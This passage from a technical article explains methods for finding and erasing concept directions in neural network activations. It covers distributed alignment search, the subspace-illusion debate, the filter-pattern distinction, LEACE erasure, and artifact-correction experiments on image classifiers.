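SAS selects features explicitly. It sets the threshold for "seldom active" to the value that gives the best AUC, and it discards features that both groups share, assuming they represent context. S&PTopK ranks the features, for instance by their weights in a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, then trains a second classifier on the top 16. It maps that classifier's weights back through the encoder, so the result is essentially a detector. SAE-LR also starts with classifier weights but maps them through the decoder, so it uses weights meant for scoring as amounts to add.

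*MAxBench* selects the features whose activity correlates most strongly with the labels, and keeps their decoder vectors as a subspace instead of combining them into one direction. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that some filtering of this sort is essential for complex images, though they found it unnecessary for simple ones.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) depends on the layers after the chosen one, which RLACE, recursive feature machines and sparse autoencoders do not use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bases DAS on an operation called an interchange intervention. The network processes two inputs, a base and a source, and the researcher replaces part of the base's activations with the corresponding part of the source's. If that part stores a particular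 fact about the input, the output should change as though only that fact had changed.

One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes p and q. The network adds the units and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. For the base input p = 0, q = 1, the units are (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is "false". For the source input p = 1, q = 1, they are (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the output to "true". But copying the first unit from the source gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is only 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the units back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate from the source and then restoring the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output becomes "true".

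DAS learns this rotation by gradient descent. When the swapped part is a single direction v, the new activations are

h' = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Orthogonal projection sets the component along v to zero, whereas a swap sets it to a value that another input produced.

The user must start with a hypothesis, written as a small algorithm with named intermediate steps. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives the answer expected when one intermediate value for the first input is replaced with its value for the second. DAS makes the corresponding swap in the network and adjusts the rotation to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's answer and the algorithm's. The usual measure of success is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

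Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of up to 100%, while the best groups of individual units found by brute-force search reached 60%. For the rival hypothesis that the layer stores the identity of the first object, DAS stayed near 50%, which is chance.

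The user normally chooses how many dimensions to swap, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn this number. Some dimensions may not belong to any step of the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as dividing the activation space into one part for each variable and an extra part for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

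DAS requires the user to specify how the output should change, so unlike a classifier, it cannot find a direction for "striped" in a network whose output has nothing to do with stripes. A direction scores well under DAS only if the later layers respond to it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that users then take a low loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

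A search can succeed by exploiting accidental structure, so finding a direction doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned the concept. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. The search didn't improve interchange accuracy in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They treat the test as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The test also shows that a sufficiently large layer contains directions that change the output in the expected way, even in a network that has never learned the concept.

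### ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning) applies output training to language models without requiring an algorithm. *MAxBench* describes its training data as responses that express the concept and responses that don't. The method learns one direction w from a language-modelling loss with a sparsity penalty, and uses w both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it.

For each token, the method computes the score w·h, where w is the direction being learned and h is the token's activation vector, and sets negative scores to zero. It averages the few highest scores in the text, multiplies w by this average, and adds the result to the activations at every token. The rest of the model then predicts the response, and gradient descent changes w to make that response more probable. The edit is called rank-one because it moves the activations along a single direction. The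 sparsity penalty pushes all but the highest scores towards zero, so that w picks out a few relevant tokens instead of the whole text.

Unlike a classifier's weights, w therefore has to cause the concept as well as indicate it. But the loss covers every word of the response, so if the responses about one concept also share a tone or format, a direction that produces that tone or format will lower the loss too. Training only ever adds w, so the objective doesn't measure what projecting it out would remove.

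### The subspace illusion

A direction that changes the output as expected may not be one the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. Swapping an activation's component along a direction v between two inputs works if that component differs between the inputs and the later layers respond to it. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of v. They call one part disconnected because activations vary along it without affecting the output, and the other dormant because activations normally stay constant along it but would affect the output if they changed. Swapping along v, the sum of the two, uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

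Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (always 0), and the third passes x to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit still has its base value of 1.

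Projection can mislead in the same way. Projecting (0.71, 0.71, 0) out of (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. The third unit still carries x, but the second unit now cancels it in the output, so x seems to be gone if only the output is checked. If another part of the network also used the third unit, x would still have its full effect there.

To look for the problem in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something away. The right next word is the other person's name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John gives away some milk, the next word should be "Mary". In two parts of the model, they used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names. One was the hidden units of an MLP layer, a block that processes each token separately, which earlier work had found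 to contribute little to this task. At least 2,304 of the hidden units' 3,072 dimensions can't affect the layer's output. The other was the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
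|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the entire layer did not help. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. Every direction there can affect the output, so the first check instead removed the part that isn't read by the three attention heads most responsible for the answer. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the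 MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the search created a pathway instead of discovering one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations on real inputs generally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so Wu and colleagues see no reason why a faithful direction should have no component along them. They regard Makelov and colleagues' findings as facts about how a network's representations are arranged. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this. In a rotated version of their three-unit network, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. The MLP layer might likewise contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel. They consider that unlikely, since such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two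 communicating parts of a model.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects the correct direction in the three-unit network. Removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The swap is weaker because the vector is shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues expected scaling it to length 1 to increase the shortfall, but scaling gives the full 5. The check still can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one, which also gives 5 once its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. Both directions reduce to the same vector because the network has only one output, so the example doesn't show whether the check works in larger networks.

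Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and note that the preference measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts of a model often share a task, so a part that removes half the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. Their second experiment, which made the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, is more open to criticism. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so Wu and colleagues expect it to fail on other pairs.

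Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same numbers, with about 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. So the two groups agree that DAS can find a useful direction in the residual stream and that this MLP layer carries little of the information, but they disagree about what a partial effect in the MLP layer means. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream or another bottleneck, and checking the result with evidence other than the final output.

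Someone who only wants to change a model's answer may not mind if the edit works through a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues point out that the success of ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by editing one layer's weights, doesn't show that the layer held the fact. Relying on a dormant pathway is a more serious problem when the goal is to remove a concept, because an edit can suppress the concept's effect on the outputs used in training while leaving the concept itself in place.

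## What mathematics shows about detecting and removing a concept

In the striped-image example, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the brightness completely, but distractors in real activations rarely cancel completely. With a slightly noisier example, we can still calculate exactly how well each direction detects a concept, how much of the concept remains after projection, and how much else the projection changes.

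### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the difference between detecting a signal and locating it when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. A classifier that detects a signal may give its largest weights to recording channels that don't contain it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains that an engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs the most accurate predictions, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which channels contain the signal.

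Haufe and colleagues call the vector that extracts a signal from the data a filter, and the vector that describes how the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a concept with label t, the pattern a is part of a model of the activations:

h = at + noise

The filter w is part of a model of the label:

w·h ≈ t

Yao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a displacement and a function that assigns scores. One example in the neuroscience paper has the same structure as the striped images, with the heartbeat in place of brightness. The best filter is (1, −1), and the pattern is (1, 0).

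### Why a classifier tilts away from the concept

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the data contain equal numbers of positives and negatives. h₁ averages 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and h₂ averages 0 for both, so the mean difference is δ = (2, 0). Within each group, the activations follow a normal distribution, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8 because a distractor affects both.

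A negative with activations (0, 1) and a positive with activations (0, −1) have the same h₁, so h₁ alone isn't enough to distinguish them. But their h₂ values indicate that the distractor has probably raised h₁ in the negative and lowered it in the positive. Subtracting 0.8h₂ from h₁ corrects for this, giving a score of −0.8 for the negative and 0.8 for the positive.

The correction leaves the gap between the groups' average scores at 2, because h₂ has the same average in both. But it reduces the variance within each group from 1 to

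1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36

No other multiple of h₂ gives a smaller variance. The best linear classifier therefore has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), and Fisher's formula S⁻¹δ gives the same direction. This direction is 39 degrees from the mean difference.

For normally distributed scores, the AUC is Φ(gap / √(sum of the two variances)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The mean difference has an AUC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, and the classifier direction has an AUC of Φ(2/√0.72) = 0.99. Real scores can be close to normal. Schnoor and colleagues found that predicted normal curves closely matched the scores of a ridge classifier for "blue" at several layers of a ResNet-18.

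A feature like h₂, which carries no information about the concept but improves the prediction, is called a suppressor variable. Its weight can be larger than that of the feature that does carry the information. In a two-channel example by Haufe and colleagues, the best filter is (1, 2), although only the first channel contains the signal. Popular explanation methods can mislead in the same way as inspecting weights by eye. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the output of such methods for a similar problem and finds that many assign importance to the suppressor.

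A change of units can tilt the classifier direction further from the concept's axis. If the values of h₁ become ten times larger, the weights change to (0.1, −0.8), which is 83 degrees from that axis, while the mean difference, now (20, 0), still lies on it. Pahde and colleagues, who applied the filter-pattern distinction to concept activation vectors, saw the same effect in a simulation that multiplied the concept's activation by 1,000. The next section covers their tests on images with inserted concepts.

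### Turning a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues prove that every filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, on the condition that the noise in the model of the activations is uncorrelated with the filter's score:

a = Σw / (w·Σw)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, positives and negatives together. In the example, h₁ has a total variance of 2, with 1 from the distractor and other noise and 1 from the difference between the groups. With w = (1, −0.8), Σw is (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0), so the conversion recovers the concept's axis from the tilted filter.

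For ordinary least squares and Fisher's discriminant, the pattern of a binary concept is always the mean-difference direction, so it can be found without training a classifier. With regularisation or another loss, the match is only approximate. The pattern can also be misleading if the filter is poor. For instance, a user who scored examples by h₁ alone, with w = (1, 0), would get a pattern proportional to (2, 0.8), which wrongly suggests that the concept affects h₂.

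To test the conversion, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. They measured the correlation between each estimated vector and the true pattern. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The converted patterns all had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, as did the plain covariance with the label.

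Real brain recordings gave similar results. The researchers extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave that is strong at rest, and checked whether a single electrical source in the brain could explain each component's pattern and filter. The correlations with such a source were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

Patterns and mean differences share two weaknesses. They can't separate a concept from something that accompanies it, such as "mustache" from "male" in CelebA. A large artefact can also dominate them even if it is only slightly correlated with the label. If an activation has a standard deviation of 100 and its average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher for positive examples, it contributes 10 to the mean difference. A much more reliable activation that rises from −1 for negative examples to 1 for positive ones contributes only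 2.

### What remains after each projection

Suppose the distractor and other noise add 1 to both activations, h₁ and h₂. A positive example has the activations (2, 1), and a negative example has (0, 1). Projecting out the mean difference sets h₁ to zero, so both examples become (0, 1). The remaining activation, h₂, has the same distribution in both groups, so a new probe has an AUC of 0.50.

Projecting out the classifier direction gives about (1.27, 1.59) for the positive and (0.49, 0.61) for the negative. The second activation was the same for both before the projection but is now higher for the positive. The new second activation is about 0.49h₁ + 0.61h₂, so the projection has copied part of the concept into an activation that didn't contain it. The groups' averages are still 1.25 apart, and a new probe reaches an AUC of 0.75.

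This direction's weight on h₂ makes it the better detector, but because of that weight, projecting the direction out removes only part of the difference between the groups.

### When no linear predictor can find the concept

*LEACE* (2023) defines activations as linearly guarding a concept if, for every convex loss, no predictor of the form w·h + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include the three classifier losses from the earlier section. The paper proves that activations meet this definition if and only if every class has the same mean, which for a binary concept is m₊ = m₋.

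If the positives and negatives have the same mean activations, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. Because the loss is convex, replacing each example's score with the average score of its group can't increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average score is the score of its mean activations. Equal means therefore give both groups the same score, which is a constant guess with an expected loss no higher than the original predictor's.

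Equal means are also necessary. If the means differ, adding a very small weight along δ to the best constant guess raises the scores of the positives relative to those of the negatives on average. This lowers the logistic regression loss, so a constant guess is not the best possible predictor.

Projecting out a unit vector v leaves a gap of δ − (v·δ)v between the means, which is zero only if v is parallel to δ. For a binary concept, the mean-difference direction is therefore the only one whose removal by orthogonal projection makes the concept undetectable to every linear predictor. Projecting out any other direction leaves a gap that grows with its angle to the mean difference, even if that direction separates the examples well.

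### The LEACE eraser

Projecting out the mean difference removes more than necessary. In the example, it discards all of h₁, including the distractor. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant vector, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

For a binary concept, the derivation takes three steps:

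1. Let w = Σ⁻¹δ be the filter, and let s = w·(h − m) be its score, where m is the average of all the activations. The covariance of any linear function u·h with the label is proportional to u·δ. Its covariance with s is u·Σw, which also equals u·δ. A linear function of the activations is therefore uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with s.
2. The smallest change that makes an activation uncorrelated with s is to subtract the part that s predicts by linear regression. For activation j, that part is s times Cov(hⱼ, s) / Var(s).
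3. Cov(hⱼ, s) is δⱼ, the jth entry of the mean difference, and Var(s) is w·δ. Applying the subtraction to every activation gives

h' = h − δ × w·(h − m) / (w·δ)

The eraser measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. An orthogonal projection uses the same vector for both steps. For concepts with more than two classes, *LEACE* gives a general formula. It transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the directions that covary with the labels, and reverses the transformation.

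In the example, the eraser subtracts h₁ − 0.8h₂ from the first activation, which leaves (0.8h₂, h₂). Here 0.8h₂ is the best estimate of the distractor's contribution, based on h₂. In the table, "centred" means that the projection keeps the average activations unchanged, which makes no difference here because they are zero.

| Edit | What (2, 1) and (0, 1) become | Mean squared change | AUC of a new probe |
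|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.99 |
| Centred projection along the classifier direction | (1.27, 1.59) and (0.49, 0.61) | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Centred projection along the mean difference | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| LEACE | (0.8, 1) and (0.8, 1) | 1.36 | 0.50 |

The concept itself accounts for 1.00 of the change in each of the last two rows. The rest is other variation in h₁. Projection along the mean difference removes all of this variation, which has a variance of 1.00, while LEACE removes only the 0.36 that can't be predicted from h₂. If the activations have a correlation of r, the mean squared change under LEACE is 2 − r². LEACE has no advantage over the projection when the activations are uncorrelated, and its advantage is greatest when one activation fully determines the distractor in the other, as with the striped images. LEACE moves both the plain image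 at (2, 2) and the striped one at (3, 2) to (2.5, 2), so the second activation still gives the exact brightness.

The same edit is optimal whichever activations one considers more important, because the derivation minimises the change in each activation separately. The edit also doesn't depend on the units of measurement, because changing them changes the filter and the pattern in opposite ways. This answers the objection of Yao and colleagues to subtracting along a classifier's weights.

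A small mean squared change doesn't guarantee that the network still works, so *LEACE* also tests the eraser in language models. The experiment removes information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", at every layer, using either LEACE or spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL is an orthogonal projection that also guarantees linear guardedness, and for binary concepts it is the same as projecting out the mean difference. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE also raised the loss less than SAL in the other six models, which suggests that much of the increase under SAL came from removing useful information other than parts of speech.

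Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make an activation vector longer. In the example, it turns (0, 2) into (1.6, 2). At some layers of some language models, activations grew so much after repeated edits that the output was no longer a valid number. *LEACE* proposes fixing this by mixing the eraser with the orthogonal projection. Any such mixture still makes the means equal, because both parts do.

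If every input's label is known, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, shows that when the two groups are the same size, it is enough to subtract δ/2 from each positive and add δ/2 to each negative. In the example, (2, 1) and (0, 1) both become (1, 1), and the mean squared change is 1.00. But because this edit depends on the label, it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear predictor to find, and EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on the edited representations.

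### A guarantee when the network's own direction is unknown

The later layers may use a different direction from the one a researcher finds. Suppose these layers compute the concept as β·h plus a constant, with unknown weights β. EleutherAI assumes only that this score, possibly after rescaling, predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. This assumption can hold even if the labels contain some errors or the network uses a related concept instead.

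Under this assumption, β·δ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the positives would score no higher on average than the negatives, and by the argument about convex losses, the predictor couldn't beat a constant guess. Conversely, any β with a positive β·δ beats a constant guess with a suitable scale and offset. The labels therefore show only that β is less than 90 degrees from the mean difference.

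Adding a unit vector u to the activations changes the score by β·u. This change is positive for every possible β if u is the mean-difference direction, but negative for some possible β if u is any other direction. For example, β = (1, 2) detects the concept in the two-activation layer with an AUC of 0.69. Adding the mean-difference direction raises the score by 1, but adding the classifier direction, about (0.78, −0.62), lowers it by 0.47. In this network, a user who added the classifier direction to strengthen the concept would weaken it.

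This guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. If β is nearly perpendicular to the mean difference, adding the mean-difference direction will have almost no effect. The guarantee also applies only to adding the direction, but there is a corresponding one for removal. After either LEACE or projection along the mean difference, positives and negatives have equal means, so every linear score has the same average for both groups, whatever β is.

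### Probes that use more than the concept

In the two-activation example, the classifier gives weight to h₂ because this improves its predictions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a classifier may use unrelated features even if the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy. They study classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, as linear SVMs do and logistic regression tends to do on separable data.

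Suppose that the first activation represents only the concept and the second only an unrelated feature. The positive examples are (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the negative examples are (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The first activation alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1. Tilting the direction to (0.89, 0.45) widens the margin to 1.12, because the two examples nearest the boundary, (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), also differ in the second activation. But the mean difference points exactly along the concept, because the second activation has the same average in both groups.

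The theorem generalises this case. If the unrelated features can separate the examples nearest the boundary, the maximum-margin classifier uses them, even if they are uninformative about the rest of the data.

Kumar and colleagues then show how projecting out such a direction damages the unrelated feature. Suppose the concept is gender, the other feature is profession, and a second classifier predicts profession from the second activation alone. Projecting out (0.89, 0.45) changes the second activation from h₂ to 0.8h₂ − 0.4h₁. For someone with activations (3, 0.5), it changes from 0.5 to −0.8, which flips the predicted profession. The profession classifier now depends on gender, which it did not use before the edit. Repeating the projection with new probes can't restore the lost information, and can eventually reduce all the activations to zero.

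The proof assumes that each feature has its own activations and that the representation is fixed, but experiments under less restrictive conditions had similar results. In one, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the concept to remove was sentence length. The task classifier did not use length at first. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly applied projections to data in which the two labels agreed 80% of the time. By the time task accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%.

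Switching to the mean difference doesn't solve the problem if the concept and the task are correlated throughout the data. Suppose that gender and profession are both coded as 1 or −1 and agree for 80% of people. The mean difference for gender is then (2, 1.2), so projecting it out also mixes the two features. Any linear eraser that achieves linear guardedness must change the information about profession, because profession alone predicts gender in these data.

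The solution is to choose different data. Kumar and colleagues obtain a cleaner gender probe by training it only on people with the same profession label, for whom the mean difference would be (2, 0). They also recommend counterfactual pairs. In either case, profession remains in the activations and still predicts gender in the full dataset, so a probe's success after removal is not always evidence that the removal failed.

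### What the theorems assume

Linear guardedness concerns convex losses, and neither accuracy nor AUC is a convex loss. Suppose an activation is always 0 for negatives, while for positives it is −1 90% of the time and 9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on squared error or logistic loss. Yet the activation with its sign reversed is higher for a random positive than for a random negative 90% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.90. The AUC of 0.50 in the two-activation example depends on the groups having the same distribution after the edit, which the theorem does not require. Nonlinear predictors can exploit differences between the groups' distributions in many more ways, as a later section shows.

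The theorems also assume that the means are known, but researchers estimate them from examples. Suppose that a layer has 768 activations, each with a variance of 1 within the groups, and that the true means are 2 apart. The covariance formula of Schnoor and colleagues implies that the error in a mean difference estimated from 50 examples per group has a typical length of √(768 × 2/50), or about 5.5. Projecting out the estimate makes the group means of those examples exactly equal but leaves the true means about 1.9 apart. With 500 examples per group, the true means are still about 1.3 apart. Researchers therefore need to test erasure on new examples.

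LEACE also needs an estimate of Σ, but errors in it matter less. The formula makes the means equal for any w that isn't perpendicular to δ, so a poor choice of w makes the edit larger than necessary but doesn't bring back the concept. Setting w to δ gives the centred projection along the mean difference.

None of these results shows that the network uses the concept. If the later layers of the two-activation network depend only on h₁ − 0.8h₂, projecting out the classifier direction sets that quantity to zero for every input. The later layers then lose the concept completely, although a new probe can still detect it in the activations with an AUC of 0.75. If the later layers depend only on h₂, the network never used the concept, and the same projection introduces it into their input. LEACE prevents both kinds of leakage, but a researcher who looks only at the activations can't tell these two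 networks apart.

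## Experiments with concepts inserted into images

The true direction of the concept was known in the worked examples of the previous section. Natural photographs don't provide it, because two photographs rarely differ only in the concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 differ in style and stroke width. The paper therefore uses approximate pairs, matching the images of two groups to minimize the total distance between their activations.

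Researchers can make exact counterfactual pairs by inserting a concept into images themselves, for example by printing a timestamp on a photograph. Subtracting the original image's activations from those of the edited image gives the true shift for that image, which they can compare with the direction each method finds. The pairs also provide a target for removing the concept. After a perfect removal, the network should classify the edited images as accurately as it classified the originals.

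### Timestamps, brightness and synthetic birds

Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into three datasets. In ISIC2019, which contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images so that a network could learn to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to estimate bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. Unlike a timestamp, the brightening affects the whole image.

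The third dataset contains computer-generated birds made with FunnyBirds, a tool that assembles birds from interchangeable parts. Each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and the other parts are random. A network therefore has to use the defining part to classify the birds. To remove the concept from an image, Pahde and colleagues swapped that part for a random alternative and kept the rest of the bird.

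Alignment is the cosine similarity between a method's direction and the true shift, averaged over the images. On all three datasets, VGG16 showed the result described earlier, in which the mean difference had better alignment but the classifier had better detection. Six other convolutional networks showed the same trend.

The scale of the activations explains part of the gap. In VGG16, ResNet50 and the small image-classification network EfficientNet-B0, the classifier directions differed most from the true shift on the activations that varied most, as expected from the effect of changing units. The mean difference showed no such pattern. Pahde and colleagues also tried CRAFT, a method that finds recurring patterns in the activations without labels. Its best direction was closer to the true shift than the SVM's but not as close as the mean difference. In practice, a person would have to inspect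 CRAFT's directions to find the right one.

However, this measure of alignment favours the mean difference. Averaging the true shifts over a set of pairs gives the average activation of the edited images minus that of the originals, which is itself a mean difference. Good alignment therefore shows mainly that the labelled examples differed little except in the concept. The network's behaviour is a more independent test.

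### Effects on sensitivity scores

A misaligned direction can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether a network uses a concept. Pahde and colleagues show this with a classifier whose score is h₁ − h₂ and a concept that raises both activations equally. The concept has no effect on the score, so the measured sensitivity should be zero. It was zero with the mean difference regardless of the distractor's orientation, but with the SVM's direction it could be positive or negative, depending on the distractor.

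For the synthetic birds, the sensitivity should be strong because the network can't classify them without the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, the value that indicates no effect. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference gave the largest possible distance, 0.5. The classifier directions gave smaller distances, although most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images. In ResNet18, all the methods gave the largest possible distance.

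This measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a method would get a perfect score even if it wrongly indicated that a red wing is evidence against the class it defines. In VGG16, the SVM's direction gave some images of wings a negative sensitivity, because noise in irrelevant parts of the image outweighed the positive contribution of the wing.

### Correcting networks with a gradient penalty

Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to make networks stop relying on the timestamp or the brightness. They did this with RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), an existing method that trains the network further with an extra term in the loss:

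λ(g·v)²

Here v is the concept direction, and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. Their product is the sensitivity that TCAV uses, so the penalty trains the network's output to be insensitive to movement along v. The extra training lasted ten epochs (passes through the training data). Pahde and colleagues used validation images to choose λ separately for each method. RR-ClArC changes the network's weights, whereas orthogonal projection changes only the activations.

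The penalty works best if v is the direction in which the concept moves the activations. In the striped example, if the network's output doesn't change along (1, 0), it can depend only on the second activation, so adding stripes no longer affects it. If the output doesn't change along the best detector, (0.71, −0.71), it can still depend on the sum of the two activations, which rises by 1 when stripes appear.

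The table shows accuracy on test images that all contain the artifact. For comparison, the second column gives the uncorrected network's accuracy on the same images without the artifact. Lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. ViT is a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other three networks are convolutional.

| Artifact and network | Clean images, uncorrected | Uncorrected | Lasso | Ridge | Logistic regression | SVM | Mean difference |
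|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, VGG16 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Timestamp, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Timestamp, ViT | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Brightness, VGG16 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Brightness, ResNet50 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
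| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brightness, ViT | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The mean difference far outperformed the classifiers only for the timestamp in VGG16, where it recovered most of the lost accuracy and they recovered little. In the other seven rows, its accuracy ranged from one point below the best classifier's to five points above. Pahde and colleagues mark its accuracy as statistically significant in four of the eight rows, none of them for ViT, where logistic regression did about as well. For the timestamp in ViT, correcting with the SVM's direction lowered the network's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.61.

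Correction with the mean difference never reduced accuracy on clean images by more than two percentage points. The classifier directions were usually harmless too, but for brightness in VGG16, accuracy on clean images fell from 0.78 to 0.72 with logistic regression and to 0.69 with the SVM.

In an earlier version of the paper, Pahde and colleagues also corrected ResNet18, with mixed results. For brightness, accuracy with the artifact was 0.67 after correction with the mean difference and 0.74 with logistic regression. They suggest the mean difference may have overlapped with other signals the network needed. For the timestamp, the mean difference gave higher accuracy with the artifact (0.73, compared with 0.60 for logistic regression), but accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

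The results also depend on the details of training, which differed between the two versions. For brightness in EfficientNet-B0, the earlier version reports an accuracy of 0.48 for logistic regression and 0.61 for the mean difference. In the published version, which used a tenth of the learning rate, both reached 0.75. The choice of layer also matters, since the mean difference was consistently ahead only in the layers near the output when Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 at each layer in turn.

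### Real artifacts in skin images

ISIC2019 also contains real artifacts, including band-aids, rulers and marks drawn on the skin. To make counterfactual pairs with these, Pahde and colleagues located the artifacts automatically, cut them out and pasted them onto clean test images.

The band-aids had little effect on accuracy, so the test could hardly distinguish between the methods. In VGG16, pasting them in lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.75. Correction raised it to 0.79 with the mean difference and to 0.78 with logistic regression or the SVM. In the other three networks, no correction changed the accuracy by more than one point.

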